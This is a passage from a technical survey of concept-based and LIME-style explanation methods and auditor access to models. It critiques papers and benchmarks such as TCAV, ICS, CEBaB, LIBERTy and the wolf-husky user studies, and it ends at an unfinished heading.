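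In their own example, an auditor wants to know whether a chat model panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the model, she has to collect answers and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets her train a classifier to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. They argue that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence than a sample of answers that the model won't adapt to the user's politics. But a linear classifier at one layer can fail when the information is present in another form. It is also much more likely to succeed, because the user's statement is in the prompt and a capable model will probably represent it. Success wouldn't show that the answers depend on the user's politics, so the auditor would have to go back to comparing outputs or start editing activations.

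Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare giving auditors access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so only the trained model provides direct evidence of how the deployed system behaves. They argue that every auditor should have at least query access, the weakest form of access to the trained model. Query access exposes few trade secrets, allows tests on cases that haven't arisen yet, and lets auditors use the same audit when the developer changes the architecture.

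They illustrate this with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If an employer has too few past applicants for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test applications, which she has to run through the tool. Query access is enough for this comparison, so she doesn't need to find a "gender" direction in the tool's activations.

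The results of such audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor and the public get the same system, and if the system doesn't treat test inputs differently. Cen and Alur go too far when they leave out these conditions, but they accept that auditors can't learn developers' intentions from queries. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and an earlier review of the training procedure might have made the company justify or abandon the choice.

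The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one is about what access is sufficient and the other is about the minimum. Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states what she will presume true, chooses an acceptable error rate, and works out what evidence could overturn the presumption. Enough queries can settle a claim about selection rates, but no number of queries can settle a claim that a model contains no hidden trigger without further assumptions, and the case for internal access is much stronger there.

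A developer can give auditors access to a model's internals without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a setup where auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and get back only the results. TCAV would fit this well, because the auditor could upload concept examples and receive the classifier's accuracy and the sensitivities without seeing any activations. The developer would still have to control what leaves the server, because some combinations of internal numbers can be used to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 nuclear inspectors do.

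Some of the laws that Cen and Alur survey support outside access to companies' systems, and others limit it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and provides for researchers to get special access to data and systems. The EU's data protection law limits auditors to measures that are necessary and proportionate, and California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

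### Concepts from queries alone

An auditor with only query access can still get a concept-based explanation if she finds and changes the concepts outside the model. UnCLE, the framework in *Beyond Attribution*, does this by replacing two parts of LIME and keeping its regression.

For a film review, a language model first lists concepts that a professional reviewer might discuss. The entries in LIME's on-off list then stand for these concepts instead of words, and a second language model rewrites the review to include the concepts marked 1 and omit those marked 0. For a photograph, a segmentation model called Segment Anything finds the objects, and an image generator paints out the ones marked 0. The model under study only has to return an output for each new text or picture.

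The explanation is only as good as these edits. In the tests, between 94.7% and 98.1% of the edited inputs had the intended concepts. On two of the four text datasets, however, GPT-4o both named the concepts and judged the rewrites. The check also ignores any other changes a rewrite may have made. If removing praise for the acting also makes a review shorter and harsher, LIME will attribute the whole change in the output to the acting.

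UnCLE's explanations did better than those from ordinary LIME in deletion tests like the one for the kidney-stone classifier. On Qwen2.5-VL, the model's probability fell by an average of 40.7 percentage points with UnCLE and 24.5 with LIME. Some of this gain may come from the size of the image parts. The test masks a percentage of the parts, not of the pixels, so it can remove more of the picture at each step when the parts are whole objects.

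A second comparison measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether an altered input would keep its original label. For a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, UnCLE's combined explanations were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% and 79.3% for two other concept-based methods. The inputs were altered by changing concepts, which is also how UnCLE gets the data it learns from.

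UnCLE calls a generative model and queries the model under study for every copy, so it is slower than LIME. *Beyond Attribution* found that UnCLE can be less accurate than the simpler methods with very little computing time, but becomes more accurate than them as the time increases.

The method with 83.4% in that comparison was Explain Any Concept (EAC). Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept*, also use Segment Anything to divide a photograph into objects, but they mask the objects instead of repainting the picture. They then calculate a Shapley value for each object. Doing this with the original network took more than 24 hours for one image, so they train a small surrogate for each image:

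surrogate(*b*) = final layer(*h*(*b*))

Here *b* lists which objects are visible, and *h* is a small network that learns to approximate the features the original network would compute. The final layer is a copy of the original network's. Sun and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but copying that layer requires its weights.

They also tested surrogates that don't use the original model's final layer, which shows how much difference the extra access makes. The insertion test starts with everything masked and reveals the highest-ranked objects first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. In the deletion test, a smaller area is better.

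| Surrogate | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the original's final layer | 81.78 | 87.08 | 12.47 | 13.71 |
| Linear model, as in LIME | 78.11 | 74.86 | 14.08 | 14.36 |
| Same network without the original's final layer | 50.40 | 42.86 | 32.87 | 38.36 |

This is one of the few experiments that vary the access while holding the method constant. Knowing the final layer improved the insertion results by about 4 and 12 points over a linear surrogate, and the deletion results by less than 2 points. It also increased the time for the ImageNet insertion test from 36 seconds to 245. Without the final layer, the small network did far worse than the linear model, so the linear model is the better choice for someone with only query access.

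Sun and colleagues also asked six graduate students which of eight explanations they found most understandable. A majority chose the same explanation for 184 of 200 images, and for 137 of those it was EAC's. This is evidence that people find EAC's explanations plausible, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to how the model works.

For images, EAC and UnCLE both use "concept" to mean an object in the picture. Objects are easier to understand than patches, but this definition doesn't let a user ask about stripes or a sepia tone. UnCLE's text version is closer to TCAV's idea of a concept, since a concept like "praise for the acting" need not correspond to any particular words. Neither method shows whether the model represents a concept internally.

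### Concept scores for one input

A user with internal access can apply TCAV's concepts to a single input. Some recent methods are designed for this. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) introduced HU-MCD, which scores its concepts both for one image and for the model as a whole. *CE-FAM* (2025) identifies the region of an image that each concept occupies and the concept's contribution.

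Shukla, Bharati and Turk, in *CAVLI*, combine LIME with TCAV directly. They fit two surrogates to the same masked copies of a photograph. The first is LIME's usual one, which predicts the class output from the visible patches. The second predicts the conceptual sensitivity instead. If the same patches have high weights in both, they conclude that the decision depends on the concept:

Concept Dependency Score = correlation between the two lists of weights × conceptual sensitivity of the original photograph

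This formula has several problems. It gives the same positive score when the correlation and sensitivity are both negative as when both are positive. Overlap between patches is also weak evidence of dependence, because a patch containing a zebra's stripes also contains part of its outline.

The choice of layer matters too. Shukla and colleagues used the penultimate layer of each network, where the gradient of the logit is usually the same for every copy. The second surrogate's weights are then all zero and the correlation is undefined, as would happen in the running example. Using probabilities instead of logits avoids the zeros, but in a two-class model with probability *p*, the sensitivity is *p*(1 − *p*) times a constant that depends on the concept. The correlation then has the same size for every concept and can differ only in sign.

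CAVLI's results agree only loosely with TCAV's. For GoogLeNet's "zebra" class, TCAV scored stripes at 0.78 and grassland at 0.62, while CAVLI's average scores were 0.17 for stripes and 0.26 for grassland. The CAVLI paper's text says that stripes had the highest average score for GoogLeNet and ResNet, but its table shows a higher score for grassland in both. Another test used a smile classifier trained on data in which women smiled more often than men. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 for smiling men, a difference that fits the bias in the data but is tiny. The paper acknowledges that the method needs more rigorous experiments and user studies.

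Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), from Schrouff and colleagues, has a firmer basis. It compares the input's activations *a* with baseline activations *a*′, which might come from a black image:

ICS = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × average sensitivity along the straight line from *a*′ to *a*

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the input contains than the baseline does, and the second measures how much the output responds to the concept. Ordinary conceptual sensitivity measures only this response. Schrouff and colleagues also propose two baselines made by editing *a*. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a fixed amount λ of the CAV, and ICS is then the output before the edit minus the output after it, so the user needs no gradients. The concept-occluding baseline moves *a* to the boundary of the classifier that produced the CAV.

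This choice makes a large difference in the running example, where the concept is negated praise, the CAV is (0, 1), and the boundary is at *h*₂ = 0.5.

| Measure | "not good film" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual sensitivity | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| ICS, empty text as baseline | −0.6 | 0 |
| ICS, concept-forgetting baseline, λ = 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| ICS, concept-occluding baseline | −0.3 | 0.3 |

With the empty text as baseline, ICS correctly gives negated praise a score of zero for "film", which doesn't contain it. The concept-forgetting baseline still removes negated praise from "film", which sets *h*₂ to −1, a value that no text can produce. The concept-occluding baseline gives "film" a positive score because the absence of negated praise helps it.

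ICS avoided an error that TCAV made in a test with a known answer. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network was right on every test image. TCAV still rated colour as significant at two of the three layers, because it counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. ICS scores were close to zero for colour, about 50% for vertical bars and about −50% for horizontal ones.

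But a low ICS doesn't always mean a concept is unimportant. For the "basketball" class of an ImageNet network, TCAV gave race a score of 0.91 and gender 0.85, while the ICS for both was no different from that of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues say this doesn't prove the model unbiased. The classifier behind the race CAV was only 75% accurate, and a poorly estimated direction can lower ICS. When the researchers reduced the number of training examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the bar test, the gap between ICS for relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%.

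They also tested whether scores for one input help people more than scores for a class. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would answer "zebra" for each of 40 photographs. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw concept scores for the whole class and 82% for those who also saw ICS scores for each photograph. Both groups with explanations saw the same concepts, so the improvement came from adding scores for the individual photograph.

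But those scores may have given away the answers. For the last layer of a two-class model with a neutral baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = (*v* · *w*/‖*w*‖)² × (*p* − 0.5)

where *w* holds the layer's weights and *p* is the predicted probability. The square is never negative, so any non-zero score is positive when the model favours the class and negative when it doesn't, even for a concept that counts against the class. The network in the study had 1,000 classes, so this formula doesn't apply exactly, but its scores could be just as revealing. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network didn't label "zebra", the scores for all the concepts were zero. Participants could have done well by answering "zebra" whenever the scores were high. Testing them afterwards on new photographs without scores would show whether they had learned anything about how the network decides.

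## Tests against the measured effect of changing a concept

Another way to test an explanation is to change one concept in an input, measure how much the model's output changes, and check whether the explanation predicted that change. A LIME-style surrogate and a CAV can both be scored against this measured change, though the numbers they produce can't otherwise be compared. The main benchmarks of this kind use text, which is easier to edit than photographs.

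### The effect that an explanation should predict

The individual causal concept effect is

effect = *f*(input with the concept changed) − *f*(original input)

The changed input should be the one that would have existed if the concept had been different, so anything the concept influences may change with it, and everything else stays the same. If *f* returns several class probabilities, the effect is a list with one number per class.

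In the invented sentiment model, deleting "not" from "not good film" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, an effect of 0.6. Deleting "good" raises it to 0.5, an effect of 0.2. The table compares these effects with three predictions. The last row represents each deletion as a step of length 1 backwards along a CAV, using the negated praise CAV for "not" and the praise CAV for "good".

| | Delete "not" | Delete "good" | Average error |
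|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The praise CAV gives the wrong sign because deleting "good" also removes the negated praise.

With several classes, the error can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an edit changes a review's probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by (0.4, 0.1, −0.5), and an explanation predicted changes of (0.2, 0, −0.2). The Euclidean distance between the two lists is 0.37. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and ignores size, is 0.02. The difference between the lists' lengths as vectors, which ignores direction, is 0.37. The error distance is the average of the three, here 0.25.

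Order-faithfulness measures only how well an explanation ranks changes. It is the share of comparisons, across all pairs of changes and all classes, in which the explanation and the measurements agree on which change has the higher effect. Random ordering would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. All three predictions in the table above score 1, although two have the wrong sign for "good", so order-faithfulness should be reported with the error distance.

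*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to the reasons a language model gives for its answers. It compares each concept's causal effect on an answer with the probability that the model's explanation names the concept as a cause.

### Edited restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while the rest stayed the same. This expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text's aspects and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor intended.

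The measured effects are still approximate, because two people can make the same change differently. In 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal, most pairs had ratings that differed by at most one star.

The benchmark measures how changing a concept affects a model's predictions, which may differ from how it affects people's ratings. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of one BERT model (an early language model, here trained to predict stars) by 1.42. A faithful explanation of that model has to reflect the 1.42-star effect.

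Three of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested need only query access to the explained model:

- **Matching:** A separate classifier predicts the review's four aspect labels. The method then finds another real review with the same labels except for the changed one, and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for the match.
- **S-Learner:** A logistic regression learns to predict the model's outputs from the four aspect labels. Changing one label and comparing the regression's two outputs gives the predicted effect.
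- **CONEXP:** The predicted effect is the model's average output on reviews with the new label minus its average on reviews with the old one. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, this credits the food with some of the effect of the service.

Abraham and colleagues compare the S-Learner to LIME, although the S-Learner fits one surrogate to a whole collection of real reviews instead of a new one for each input.

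The other methods use the model's internals. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the activations and removes the direction it finds. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the activations *a* become *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*. INLP repeats this process on the remaining activations, here ten times, after which a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. The predicted effect is the resulting change in the model's output. CausaLM instead retrains the language model so that its activations lose the concept but keep a related one. Abraham and colleagues also adapted TCAV and ConceptSHAP to predict effects on individual reviews.

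These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | Access | Knows the new label | Euclidean | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | query | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | query | yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | query | yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | internal | no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | internal | no | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
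| TCAV | internal | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | internal | no | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | none | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues included matching only as a simple baseline but concluded that it captured the effects best. INLP tied with it on cosine distance. The S-Learner deserves more credit, though. On BERT, its three errors average 0.64, compared with 0.62 for matching, and its average is lower than matching's on two of the other three models, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older kind of network). INLP's good result did not hold on GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00, no better than a random guess.

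### Why TCAV did no better than guessing

Abraham and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to explain the poor results for TCAV and ConceptSHAP. The results are probably due in part to how they trained the CAVs. Their CAV for food separates reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. It therefore represents whether a review mentions the food, which doesn't change when the food goes from terrible to excellent.

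A method with such a CAV can't distinguish a change from its reverse. Suppose it predicts the same effect for both, and this prediction has cosine similarity *s* with the true effect of the first change. Its similarity with the true effect of the reverse change is then −*s*, so the two cosine distances are 1 − *s* and 1 + *s*, which average to 1. TCAV's average distance was between 1.00 and 1.02 on all four models with five star ratings.

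INLP was not given the new label either, but the effect of erasing a concept depends on what is already in the review. Removing praise for the food should lower the rating and removing a complaint should raise it, so INLP can still get the direction of the change right. Its estimate is the same whether praise becomes a complaint or disappears, which may be why it estimated the size of the change badly.

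TCAV's predicted effects also seem to have been close to zero. An explanation that always predicts almost no change has a Euclidean error and a size error that are both close to the size of the true effect. TCAV's two errors on BERT were similar, at 0.82 and 0.78. When the models predicted only a positive or negative rating, the true effects were smaller on average, and TCAV's Euclidean error fell to 0.31, the same as the S-Learner's. This is weak evidence for TCAV, because predicting no change at all would have done about as well.

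The benchmark shows that this adaptation of TCAV can't predict the effects of edits, partly because a CAV of length 1 doesn't indicate how far a real change moves the activations. The benchmark doesn't test the TCAV score itself, which counts only signs.

### Learning from counterfactuals, or writing them

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the proxy, using edited reviews, which none of the original methods learned from. The proxy starts as a copy of the explained model and learns to match its outputs on ordinary reviews. It also learns to predict the explained model's output on an edited review from only the original review and a description of the change.

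Wu and colleagues tried two ways of describing the change to the proxy. In the first, they add a special token to the review that stands for, for example, "food becomes negative". In the second, they reserve part of the proxy's activations for each aspect. To make the food negative, they replace the food part with the same part from any other review that is negative about the food. The proxy gets no other information about the change, so training forces it to keep the information it needs about the food in that part.

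Wu and colleagues trained proxies on original reviews paired with either human edits or matched reviews, which are cheaper to collect. For BERT, the lowest Euclidean error of any earlier method was 0.74. The proxy with special tokens reduced it to 0.63 with matched pairs and 0.45 with human edits. Giving the S-Learner the human edits as well reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues attribute the proxy's larger improvement to its training objective, but the S-Learner also has little room to improve because it is a logistic regression that takes only four labels as input.

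A proxy predicts effects well, but it is another neural network, so a user has to test one change at a time instead of reading a few coefficients as she can with the S-Learner. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original model, since it was about as accurate and predicted the effects of changes on its own outputs even better than on the original's.

A language model can also write the edited review, after which the user queries the explained model on both versions. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of edits and asked it for new ones. The Euclidean error for the LSTM was 0.49 when the examples were human edits, lower than the 0.54 of the proxy with reserved activations, and 0.76 when they were matched reviews. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, also told the language model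 which related concepts to leave unchanged. They found this very effective, but every explanation requires a call to a large model, so they proposed an improved form of matching that needs less computation.

*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* found that language models write fluent rewrites but struggle to keep the changes minimal.

### Texts from a simulated world

CEBaB has short reviews and only four concepts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark by simulating the process that produces each text. They wrote equations that set each concept's value from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o turned these values into a text, using a template for the structure and a persona for the author's background. To create the counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it with the same noise,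 and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same template and persona.

In one dataset, for example, the equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. If the noise is 0.8, a male African American nurse gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. A female African American nurse with the same noise gets 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. Changing the gender therefore changes the department, and the individual causal concept effect includes the model's response to both changes.

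The three datasets contain texts of just over 300 words on average:

- **Workplace violence:** A model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether she will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- **Disease detection:** A model reads a post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- **CV screening:** A model reads a job applicant's personal statement and gives it one of three grades.

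The benchmark measures how a model responds to the texts, so its equations don't have to be true of real nurses or applicants. It does matter whether the texts express the intended values. Human annotators found 94.2% of these values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the CV dataset.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned three (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the simulated data and gave two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) only instructions. They compared eight explanation methods, five of which were forms of matching. Each form looks among 500 texts for the three most similar ones that have the new value of the concept:

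- Approx looks for the same predicted values of all the other concepts.
- ConVecs compares the predicted probabilities of those values, so near misses count for something.
- Three semantic versions compare the texts' embeddings, which come from a general sentence model, from DeBERTa before fine-tuning, or from a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label.

The sixth method, generation, used Gemini-1.5-Pro to rewrite the texts. The seventh, LEACE, erases a concept from the activations as INLP does, but calculates the smallest sufficient change in one step. The eighth was ConceptSHAP with CAVs as its concepts.

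Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on disease detection, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only on the three fine-tuned models, so LEACE's scores can't be compared with the other methods' overall averages. The last two columns of the table below give averages of the published results for that same dataset and those models.

| Method | Error distance, all | Order-faithfulness, all | Error distance, LEACE's cases | Order-faithfulness, LEACE's cases |
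|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Sentence-model matching | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Matching before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | not run | not run | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching did best in both comparisons, and LEACE did worst in the one that included it. LEACE's error varied greatly between models. It was 0.46 on T5, slightly better than matching before fine-tuning, and 0.87 on Qwen. Erasure also cannot predict the effect of adding a symptom that the original post did not mention.

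ConceptSHAP was included only in a second test, which checked whether each method ranked the concepts correctly for a whole dataset. It averaged between 0.33 and 0.45 on the three datasets, while fine-tuned matching averaged between 0.78 and 0.88. LEACE did better here than in the first test. On disease detection it scored 0.62, ahead of generated counterfactuals (0.43) and matching before fine-tuning (0.56) on the same three models. Small differences in this test mean little, because seven symptoms form only 21 pairs and each model's score is a share of those pairs. The test also suits ConceptSHAP badly, because the correct ranking is based on how far each concept moves the output, while ConceptSHAP scores concepts by how much they add to accuracy.

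The counterfactuals show how strongly a model responds to a concept, even without an explanation method. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and found that GPT-4o responded weakly to some demographic concepts. Changing an applicant's gender moved its output by 0.21, compared with an effect of 0.37 on the grade in the simulation. They suggest that safety training reduced these responses, but their other results fit that explanation less well. On workplace violence, GPT-4o responded to race more than any other model did, and more than the simulation warranted. Llama responded almost equally weakly to every concept there, including a nurse's department and seniority.

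### Why generated counterfactuals lost their lead

Generated counterfactuals did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how the two benchmarks define the right answer. In CEBaB, a person makes a small edit to a short text, which a language model can imitate closely. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows from the simulation's equations, which the language model is not given. When asked to change the nurse's gender, the model is unlikely to also move her to intensive care. Matched texts come from the same simulation, so they reflect the relationships in its equations.

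On CEBaB, GPT-3 did much better when its examples showed how people had edited reviews, which supports the first half of this explanation. Proxies trained on human edits may have benefited from the same resemblance.

But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote the original texts and the reference counterfactuals, and therefore all the matched texts, while Gemini wrote the generated ones. A model's output could change because Gemini writes differently, even if Gemini changed the concept correctly. Using GPT-4o for the rewrites too would help separate the effect of writing style from the effect of how the concept was changed.

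The choice of prompt made only a small difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and used the one that told Gemini which concepts to keep fixed and which might change as a result. They call this prompt the best, but in their results another prompt, "Fix All", had a lower error (0.54 compared with 0.57) and better order-faithfulness. Fine-tuned matching had an error of about 0.28 on the same data and models, so switching prompts would not have closed the gap.

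An edit that changes only an applicant's stated gender has a real effect on the model's output, and someone checking for discrimination may want to measure that effect. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that human edits test how well a method imitates human editing, and not causal effects. LIBERTy's counterfactual changes gender along with the education and work experience that gender influences in the simulation. It shows how the model would treat an applicant whose whole history had followed from another gender. Because this is a different effect, a method can estimate one accurately and the other inaccurately.

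### Whether internal access helps

On both benchmarks, the best method tested needed only queries to the explained model. The methods also differed in what other information they used, so this result doesn't show that reading a model's activations is unhelpful.

On CEBaB, matching and the S-Learner used predictions of all four aspect labels, as well as the new label of the changed aspect. The four internal methods used neither. CONEXP needed only queries to the model and used the old and new labels, but not the labels of the other aspects. Its results for BERT were close to INLP's on average. The ranking therefore follows the methods' information about concepts as closely as it follows their access to the model. Abraham and colleagues attribute part of the result to this difference in information.

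Abraham and colleagues also used the internal methods for tasks the methods were not designed for. INLP and CausaLM can only remove a concept, but many of the test cases replaced praise with a complaint or the reverse. ConceptSHAP was designed to divide up accuracy, so they had to adapt it to divide up class probabilities.

In contrast, the proxies' results suggest that using the explained model's weights helps, since the proxies start from those weights and did better than every earlier method. But they were also given the new label and trained on counterfactual pairs. Giving the same training to a proxy that starts from a different network would show how much the weights contributed.

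Fine-tuned matching also uses activations, but takes them from a separate DeBERTa that the user trains. Its advantage was greatest when the explained model was itself a DeBERTa trained for the same task, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.34 for the next best method. For Llama and GPT-4o, its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.48 for the next best method. Activations seem most useful for matching when they come from a network similar to the explained model. Someone with internal access could use the explained model's own activations, which may work even better.

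Neither benchmark included ordinary LIME with words as features. If somebody identified the words that praise the food, LIME could predict the effect of removing that praise by adding up their weights. It couldn't predict the effect of replacing "excellent" with "terrible", because "terrible" isn't in the original text and so has no weight. The S-Learner's good results aren't evidence that LIME would do well, because the S-Learner uses the concepts themselves as features.

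A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labels and the same description of the change. An internal method could compute a PatternCAV (a difference between average activations) that points from the old label to the new one, add it to the review's activations, and run the rest of the network. This shift has a realistic size as well as a direction, unlike a CAV of length 1. In the running example, the shift from negated to plain praise is (0, −1). Adding it to "not good film" gives a score of 0.9, the same score the model returns when "not" is deleted. Comparing this method with an S-Learner that used the same reviews and labels would show much more directly what the activations add.

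## Whether the explanations help people find a model's faults

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately without helping anyone notice that the model is faulty. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a model with a known fault and record whether they distrust it, name the cause or predict its mistakes. Most studies have tested LIME and concept explanations separately, and the most direct comparison used language models instead of people.

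### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

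| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, more than chance would explain. But no control group answered twice without explanations. Some students might have found the pattern on a second look, since both mistakes already pointed to it, and being asked again may have made them suspect that something was wrong. The fault also suited LIME, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph and is easy to recognise.

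Fel and colleagues tested their concept method, CRAFT, on a version of this task that does have a group without explanations. It belongs to a benchmark that Colin, Fel and others had created earlier with 1,150 online participants. People study photographs with a model's predictions, then predict its answers on new photographs without any explanations. The benchmark has two other tasks: classifying leaves, which laypeople find hard, and telling red foxes from kit foxes, which stands for complex failures. These are people's average accuracies over three sessions:

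| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Gradient saliency map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT with heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The benchmark did not include LIME. The closest method to LIME is occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM makes a heat map from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

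CRAFT did best on the snow task, but most of its lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with heat maps. The concepts alone were only about two points ahead of Grad-CAM, and ACE, which also extracts concepts, did worse than occlusion. On the leaf task, CRAFT was barely ahead of a plain saliency map. On the fox task, no method improved accuracy over giving no explanation, and the concept methods lowered it by 7 to 13 points. None of the original benchmark's eight conditions was a concept method, so the people shown concept explanations probably took part later, and small differences between them and the other groups may not mean much.

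### Words that should not matter

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on misleading words like "Posting" and one trained on messages with many of those words removed. To test which classifier worked better outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages on Christianity and 819 on atheism.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
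|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who relied on the usual test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. The participants compared explanations of the two classifiers' predictions on six documents, with up to six words per explanation. Four groups of 100 people differed in how the words were chosen (LIME or greedy word removal) and how the documents were chosen (submodular pick or at random).

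All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. LIME did better than greedy removal, and submodular pick did much better than random choice. But no group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations added. The participants also knew they had to choose one classifier, which is easier than deciding whether a single classifier has a fault.

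In a second experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Each person saw ten explanations, each containing ten words. Ten people produced ten new classifiers, five more people worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, more with submodular pick than with random documents. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Of the about 200 words deleted with submodular pick, at least half of the participants agreed on 174.

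That agreement suggests the method worked because a word like "Posting" is plainly irrelevant to religion. People judged the words only by their meaning, so they would probably have kept a religious word that was common in one newsgroup only by accident.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who knew that a random quarter of the features were untrustworthy and had to reject any prediction that would change without them. LIME gave the best F1 scores for all four kinds of classifier on both sets of product reviews. Part of its lead over greedy removal may come from the rules of the simulation. A user of LIME could subtract the weights of the untrustworthy words and see whether the prediction changed, but a user of greedy removal rejected a prediction if the list of words explaining it included any untrustworthy word.

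*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested explanations of biased loan models on people. LIME's display gave the highest average comprehension score, 41.2, compared with 39.7 and 38.7 for two displays of Shapley values and 23.0 for Anchors. Participants who understood a model better tended to trust it less, largely because they noticed more bias. Lower trust is appropriate for a biased model, but the correlation was only −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. The scores also reflect the design of each display. Participants singled out LIME's bar chart of probabilities and table of feature effects as helpful, and another method could use the same layout.

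### Pictures with captions

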